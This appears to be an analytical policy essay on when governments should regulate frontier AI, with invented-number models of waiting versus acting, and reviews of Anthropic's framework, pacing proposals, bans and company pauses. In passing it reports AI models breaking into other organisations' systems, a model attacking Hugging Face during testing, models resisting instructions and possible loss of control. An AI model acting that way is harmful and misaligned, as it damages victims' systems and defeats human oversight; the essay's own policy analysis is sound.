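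Whether a government should wait can depend on whether research can reveal harm before AI is used, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that AI brings benefits of 10 a year, that there is a 35% chance it is harmful, and that a harmful AI also does damage of 30 a year. The government plans for two years. Using AI everywhere in the first year loses 0.5 on average (10 − 0.35 × 30), but it reveals whether AI is harmful, so the government can stop if it is. There is a 65% chance that AI is safe and brings another 10 in the second year, which adds 6.5 on average, for a total of 6. If only use can reveal the harm, waiting a year is worth 0, because the government learns nothing from it. But if a year of research would reveal the harm, waiting avoids the first year's loss and is worth 6.5.

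| How the government learns | Best plan if it can withdraw AI | Best plan if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Use AI everywhere at once: 6 | Start at about half scale: 1 |
| From a year of research | Wait a year: 6.5 | Wait a year: 6.5 |

When the government can't withdraw AI, using it everywhere at once loses 1 on average over the two years. Starting at half scale does better because it might reveal the harm while exposing only half of the economy to it.

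Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off California, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting it down. They thought the second case was often more relevant, at least for environmental damage, and that the facts of each situation determine which case applies.

The answer for AI depends on the danger. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for physical products but can miss effects that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first but change people's behaviour more broadly once it is in use. Nobody can learn much about unemployment from a laboratory test either. But evaluators can test whether a model can break into computers, so a government doesn't have to let the public use it first. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption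 is therefore closer to the truth for hacking and loss of control, except that a test can itself harm people outside the laboratory. The model that attacked Hugging Face was being tested at the time.

### A decision in numbers

Neither model includes the chance that the government loses its power to act while it is learning. The following example does, again with invented numbers. A danger is real with probability 0.3 and would do harm of 100. A rule against it costs 10. If the government writes the rule now, it misses its target with probability 0.4 because too little is known, and then prevents nothing. If the government waits, it finds out whether the danger is real and how to prevent it, but the window closes during the wait with probability q. There are three strategies, with these expected costs:

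- Acting once now costs 10 for the rule, plus the harm if the danger is real and the rule misses: 10 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 22.
- Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, the government pays 10 for a good rule when the window is still open and suffers the harm when it isn't: 0.3 × [10(1 − q) + 100q] = 3 + 27q.
- Acting now and revising costs 10 for the first rule. If the danger is real and the rule misses, the government pays another 10 to correct it, provided the window is still open: 10 + 0.12 × [10(1 − q) + 100q] = 11.2 + 10.8q.

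If the window can't close, waiting leads to a loss of 3, compared with 22 for acting once, so the opportunity to decide later is worth 19. That value falls as q rises and reaches zero when q is about 0.70. Waiting is better than acting and revising only if q is below about 0.51. A government that can revise its rule has no reason to choose acting once, because the loss is never smaller than from acting and revising.

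A tenfold increase in the harm changes the result much more than it might seem to:

| | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting once now | 22 | 130 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 3 + 27q | 3 + 297q |
| Expected cost of acting now and revising | 11.2 + 10.8q | 11.2 + 118.8q |
| Waiting beats acting once if q is below | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Waiting beats acting and revising if q is below | 0.51 | 0.05 |

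If the harm is 1,000, even a 6% chance that the window closes makes waiting the worse choice. The rule still costs only 10, so the government risks little by passing one that proves unnecessary.

A forecast of the closing event gives a value for q. In the invented forecast used earlier to illustrate lead times, a government that needs 30 months to bind developers had a 31% chance of being late if it started at once and a 44% chance if it waited a year. Waiting would therefore make it late in about 18% of the cases in which an immediate start would have been in time. If q is 0.18 and the harm is 100, the expected loss is about 8 from waiting and 13 from acting and revising, so waiting is better. If the harm is 1,000, the expected losses are 56 and 33, so acting is better. Two legislators could therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions because one is thinking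 of expensive hacking and the other of an AI takeover.

The third strategy looks good partly because the example assumes that the legislature will correct a failed rule. A legislature that rarely revises its laws has a stronger reason to get the first one right. If there is only an even chance that the legislature corrects a failed rule while the window is open, waiting is better for any q below 0.63 when the harm is 100, and for any q below 0.28 when the harm is 1,000.

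The example also makes waiting look better than it should, because it assumes that a later rule always works. If the later rule and any revision each fail one time in five, then for a harm of 100, waiting beats acting and revising only when q is below 0.37, rather than 0.51.

### Why a rule can come too soon

Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 is a good defence of waiting because he was already worried at the time. Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but it did not know how best to test for these risks or reduce them. Amodei refers to the Collingridge dilemma and to an argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well.

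He says his own company, Anthropic, has made the mistake he feared legislators would make. Its voluntary policy sets out which precautions its models need. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, he writes, unimportant items were likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were left off the list. The 95% seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement, but he says the company has seen the problem several times. Anthropic could rewrite its policy when this happened, but Congress would find it much harder to rewrite a law.

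The EU's experience supports waiting. Parliament could add duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act in 2023 only because the bill was still under negotiation. If the EU had passed the law quickly, it would have needed a second law to cover ChatGPT.

A failed early law could also make it harder to pass a better one later. In its 2024 call for regulation, Anthropic wrote that one of the worst possible outcomes would be for people to associate rules meant to prevent catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules. In the worked example, that association would make the legislature less likely to revise a rule that missed its target.

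Amodei still favored some early action. In those years, Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety supported disclosure laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs, which he says "preserve optionality". These measures resemble the option that Sunstein wants regulators to buy, because they cost relatively little and make a later rule quicker to design. The case for this approach is even stronger for people who believe, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will change society over decades, since they would put q close to zero for most harms.

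Amodei's account probably overstates how little people knew in 2024. Anthropic had already warned of cyberattacks and weapons in 2023. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered mass-casualty weapons, very damaging cyberattacks on infrastructure, and serious harm that a model caused with little human direction. These categories overlap with three of the four areas in which he now wants mandatory tests. Legislators could name the main dangers in 2024, but they couldn't say what a reliable test for them would look like. His argument is therefore much stronger against detailed testing rules in 2024 than against a law that told developers which dangers to prevent.

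### When the evidence comes too late

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published for some thirty governments in January 2025, calls the choice policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may no longer be possible to reduce the risk, for instance because AI's abilities have suddenly jumped. Bengio and his colleagues do not conclude that governments should always act early, but they think the problems caused by waiting can arrive faster than Collingridge did. His example was cars, which took decades to become hard to control, whereas a jump in AI's abilities could take months.

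Loss of control is an extreme case because the evidence that would convince everybody might be the event itself. People could learn from car accidents because each one left everyone else able to respond. A legislature that waits for proof of a permanent loss of control would get it too late to act. It has to rely on weaker evidence, such as tests in which a model resists instructions or smaller incidents that people manage to contain, and that evidence has to arrive early enough for a law to take effect before control is lost.

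Waiting also doesn't guarantee that evidence will arrive. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can decide what to publish unless a law requires disclosure. METR could show that Anthropic's public report had understated how fast its research was going, but only because Anthropic let METR see the private version. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the first aim of regulation should therefore be to produce evidence. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay rules that would have hurt them. This history is a reason to ask who controls the missing information, but it doesn't prove that such demands are wrong, because an industry can make them in bad faith even when the evidence really is thin.

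A legislature that waits may also end up acting in a hurry. Anthropic warned in 2024 that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing harm. A year of waiting improves a law only if legislators and officials use it to study the problem, draft and test proposals, and hire people who understand the technology. Otherwise, if an accident forces them to act, they will know no more than they did before and have less time to think.

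### What has happened since 2024

In computer security, Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face have strengthened the case for acting early. If the probability of a real danger rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and legislators have learned enough to halve the chance that a rule misses its target, waiting is better than acting and revising only when q is below about 0.06, even with a harm of 100. The evidence people were waiting for has arrived, so they can learn much less by waiting longer.

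The attack also supports Amodei's point about premature detail, because the model behind it was unreleased, and a law that only required tests before release would have missed it. The SAFE AI Act, drafted after the attack, would also require tests before internal use, so legislators evidently learned from it. But they would have learned the same thing with a weaker law already in force, and they could have amended that law instead of starting from nothing.

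The evidence on recursive self-improvement is more evenly divided. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up, with AI as a major cause, favours early action. The Princeton experiments, in which AI agents failed to produce acceptable research papers on open-ended questions, support the view that there is more time. There is still little public evidence either way on weapons.

The first state laws also provide some evidence about whether early legislation slows AI developers. California's SB 53 has bound the largest developers since January 2026, and Anthropic's research went faster that year than before, so the disclosure duties did not visibly slow the company down. This is little evidence about the effect of mandatory tests, which could delay a release for months, but it makes it hard to argue that a modest law has to wait until every danger is clear.

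Amodei's proposals show how quickly a law designed around present evidence can become outdated. In June 2026 he declined to propose anything harsher than testing, but by the end of November, five months later, he was asking for limits on the speed of AI development. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. With a similar delay, even if Congress had followed his June advice at once, developers would still have been preparing for the testing rules when he called for the limits.

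## Ways to gain time: faster government or slower AI development

The latest start date depends on the date of the closing event and the lead time, so a government running late can try to change either. In the invented forecast used earlier, a government that needed 30 months to bind developers had a 31% chance of being too late. If it cut its lead time to 15 months, the chance would fall to about 14%. Halving the pace of AI development would help just as much, because 15 months of AI progress would then take 30 months. With both changes, the chance would be about 6%.

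Speeding up government is easier in practice than slowing AI development, because a legislature can shorten much of its own lead time, while a slowdown works only if every developer near the frontier takes part.

### Rules that bind developers sooner

Congress could pass a short law that states its aims and let an agency write the details, an approach called delegated rule-making. This would save little time on the first rules, which US agencies often take years to write, but it would save more when the rules have to change. If a threshold for computing power became outdated, a new law would take 30 months to bind anyone, on the timetable assumed earlier for the SAFE AI Act. An agency as quick as the fastest in the 2009 sample could change the threshold in about a year. However, delegation risks giving officials wide powers with few checks. It is also open to legal challenge. In 2024, the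 Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so court disputes over a vague delegation could cancel out the time saved.

An if-then rule takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or risk. For example, a law might say that if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, its developer must meet a stated security standard before using it. Suppose such a capability appears in 18 months and the government needs 30 months to make a rule that binds developers. If the government starts on an if-then rule now, the rule will be ready in month 30, rather than in month 48 if it waits for the capability to appear. The time saved equals the time until the capability appears, up to the full time needed to make the rule.

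AI companies have made voluntary if-then commitments since 2023. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a rough first version of a product that a company releases early and keeps improving. He thought research alone could take decades to produce mature standards. A legislature can copy this approach only if it revises its laws often, so if-then rules work best with an agency that can adjust the thresholds. Somebody also has to notice when a model crosses a threshold. Companies have little reason to look hard for a result that would interrupt their work, and METR's finding about Anthropic's own threshold became public almost four months late.

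Standing emergency powers can save nearly the whole lead time, because officials can issue an order within days, as they did in June when they made Anthropic suspend two models. They are also the easiest powers to abuse, and a president could use them against a company whose politics he dislikes. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. The problem is real, but the complaint is unfair to Amodei, who asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his June essay.

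Governments can also license and inspect private evaluators instead of hiring enough staff to test every model. In his June essay, Amodei calls this a "regulatory markets" approach. It could save a year or more of recruitment, but evaluators who depend on AI companies for business may go easy on them. Even the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, had this problem when it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later blamed the crashes partly on conflicts of interest in this arrangement.

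A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It can speed up the vote, because opponents have less to fear from a temporary rule. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, with most of its provisions set to expire after two years. No one knows how many months such a clause would save on an AI bill, and the law may lapse too soon or become permanent. Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, but made permanent most of the surveillance powers it had passed as temporary measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

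### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) combined several of these tools in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it released with Amodei's June essay. The framework's duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

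Developers would test their own models and publish a report on the risks every six months, or more often if AI progress accelerates. They would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

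If Congress took a year to pass such a law, outside evaluation would begin after 18 months, a year before most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would. In the invented forecast, this would cut the chance of being late from 31% to about 18%. The framework saves that year mainly by letting evaluators start before the government has written testing standards or built its own laboratory.

But Anthropic concedes that few such evaluators exist. METR spent 11 weeks on one question at one company. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they have the full access Anthropic promised, arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies hold some of it back to protect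 their trade secrets.

Companies could also shop around for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators. These are good remedies, but setting them up would take up some of the time the framework saves.

Anthropic has not settled how the government would stop a dangerous model, but it lists options. Under one, the agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the agency could not stop a model that a qualified evaluator had wrongly cleared. Under another option, the agency would have to sue. If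 a catastrophe was imminent, it could get a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Zvi doubts that audits like these would constrain developers. He says Anthropic wrote one set of safety procedures to comply with California's SB 53 and uses another for its real decisions. Developers could likewise write six-monthly reports just to comply, unless the agency is willing to punish poor ones.

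### Pacing the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei proposed pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safeguards and government can keep up. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. His urgency comes partly from the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

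His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that others can check whether they keep their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law now stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

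The Anthropic co-founder wants companies to begin without waiting for legislation, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports on five principles for regulation that Anthropic's CEO proposed in November. Under one, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Under another, authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of capability before its developer met the matching safety standards.

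The waiting period would slow developers more as AI took over more of their research. If a company needs six months to build each generation with the help of the last, a wait of two or three months stretches the cycle to eight or nine. If AI shortened those six months to one, the same wait would stretch the cycle to three or four. Even if AI could design its successor overnight, the company could complete only about four to six generations a year. The limit would be looser in practice, because the company could keep using its older model during the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which by the same arithmetic would allow 26 generations a year.

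Employees of frontier AI companies had asked for less in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter about competitive pressure that more than a thousand of them signed, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises this distinction, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. If governments build the tools now, a later decision to slow down could take effect sooner.

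*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes statements of support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

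### Calls for a halt or a ban

Sanders's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was operating and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). For violations, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force a company to dissolve.

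The pause could last almost five years if a Department of AI opened as quickly as the Department of Homeland Security did and then took four years to write its rules, the average in the 2009 sample. Homeland Security took over most of its agencies in March 2003, nine months after President Bush proposed the department, and those agencies already existed. The pause would probably be shorter, because it would give AI companies a strong reason to help finish the rules, whereas under present law they lose nothing when regulators are slow.

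The bill's definition of superintelligence may cause more trouble. According to MeriTalk, the definition in a summary of the bill covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The word usually means something much more capable, and a court might apply this definition to models that companies already sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance in the present Congress, and Sanders plans to revive it in January. In a Senate speech in early December, he admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

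Phil Aroneanu, who directs the Irreplaceable campaign for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write good legislation, according to WPXI. But Congress would first have to pass a law imposing the pause, which would also take time.

If the ban on superintelligence that Miotti wants held everywhere, it would prevent the event that ends governments' time to act, rather than postpone it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* contrasts Sanders's permanent ban with OpenAI's proposal for limits that could loosen over time. The two policies would have different results only if someone finds a way to control a superintelligence.

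### Pauses by the companies

Some companies held back models in the autumn of 2026 without a law that required it:

| Company | Announced | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Better security and alignment |
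| Anthropic | 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Risk of misuse |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days for each model | Time for people to study the model |

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's decision alongside a series of incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic says no particular incident caused its own delay.

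Anthropic has used the delay to move dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. It has also found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far, according to Punto Informatico. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay slows the company by less than six weeks.

There is little sign that any government used the time. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had published their outline before Anthropic announced the delay, and Congress was nearing the end of its session. Six weeks is also only about a twentieth of a 30-month lead time. Other developers did not stop either, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

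Holding back a release also addresses only some of the risk. Elon Musk thinks that research is unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect people from criminals who misuse a model, but the company would keep running the model internally and could still lose control of it.

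Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. WPXI reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news in Amodei's essay could explain the rise. One day's trading can't show that a long slowdown would be affordable, but it gives some reason to doubt that investors always punish caution.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals, especially in China, would not. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans worked at half speed and the Chinese did not slow down, the Chinese would close a 12-month lead in two years, and the Americans would have delayed their own progress by 12 months. A slowdown on one side can never gain more time than that side's lead, so the United States alone could gain at most a year, the lower end of Amodei's "year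 or two".

Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead over China by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country and stopping companies there from stealing models or copying them by training on their outputs. Zvi argues that the lead is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers would find it much harder to advance the frontier than to follow it. If he is right, slowing American AI development would slow China's too.

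But export controls make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". He also reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei may therefore have to choose between a short slowdown that relies on the American lead and a longer one that needs Chinese consent.

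A pause in training could also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because factories would keep making chips. Suppose the world's AI computing power continued to double every ten months, as Epoch AI estimated in early 2025. After a 20-month pause, companies would have four times as much computing power and could train a much larger model straight away. They would have skipped the intermediate models, which might have revealed new dangers while those dangers were still manageable. Critics call the unused computing power an overhang.

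The jump would probably take AI no further than it would have got without the pause. The harm would come from how sudden the jump was, and governments could reduce that harm by letting training runs grow in stages. They could also cap the size of training runs permanently. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used in the largest runs grew four to five times a year, while better methods made each operation about three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 13.5 each year. With a cap, only the threefold gain from better methods would remain, so progress that would otherwise take a year would take log 13.5 ÷ log 3, or about 2.4 years. A capability otherwise 30 months away would be almost six years away. The cap would gain less time if AI systems made the search for better methods much faster.

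Amodei raised another objection to the pause proposed in 2023, asking what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people much, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes today's models are an excellent source of evidence about those dangers. Companies would spend any time gained now on alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

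Governments, like AI companies, need a plan for using the time a slowdown would give them. If a slowdown delayed the event that ends their chance to act by a year, but Congress felt less urgency and delayed its bill by a year too, Congress would be no less likely to act too late. Amodei says society would also have more time for public debate, which is true, but debate doesn't commit a legislature to anything. Sanders's bill handles this problem better than a voluntary slowdown does, because its pause would last until the rules were ready.

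### Making society harder to hurt

A government can also prepare people and infrastructure to withstand dangerous AI. If hospitals and power companies fixed software flaws within a week, a model that found thousands of them would do less damage, and it would matter less whether a testing law took effect in time. Gold reports that in July Altman gave this as a reason for slowing down, saying society needed enough time "to harden around these new capability levels".

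The second half of Anthropic's framework lists such measures. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend some of them, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA. For defense against biological attacks, the framework adds systems that can detect an unknown germ early and stocks of reusable respirators for essential workers. For defense against cyberattacks, it includes a reserve of control equipment for power and water companies. It also calls for enough staff to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as today, each in under seven days.

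Anthropic says the most important of these defences take years to build and that nobody can set them up in a crisis. It also concedes that people know much less about how to make society resilient to a loss of control. Respirators and repaired software would do little against a superintelligence that people could no longer stop, so resilience extends the deadlines for dealing with misuse far more than it extends the deadline Hinton gave Congress.

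### If the forecasts are wrong

Dangerous capabilities could arrive much later than the warnings suggest, or sooner. The measures differ in how well they would cope with each mistake:

| Measure | If the danger comes later | If it comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Helps against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers | Helps only as far as it is finished |
| Outside evaluation and incident reports | Provide evidence for better rules | Give officials a warning to act on |
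| If-then rules | Cost little until a model crosses a threshold | Help if they are already in force |
| Emergency powers | Remain open to abuse | Can stop a model within days |
| Waiting period between generations | Delays each generation by up to three months | Slows the fastest developers most |
| Halt or ban | Delays AI's benefits, perhaps for years | Prevents the danger if it covers every developer |

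People who doubt the forecasts can still support resilience, outside evaluation and if-then rules, because these measures would be worth having or have few drawbacks even if the doubters were right. But a halt would have drawbacks from the first day. To support one, they would have to believe that the danger is both near and severe, or that the benefits of AI can wait.
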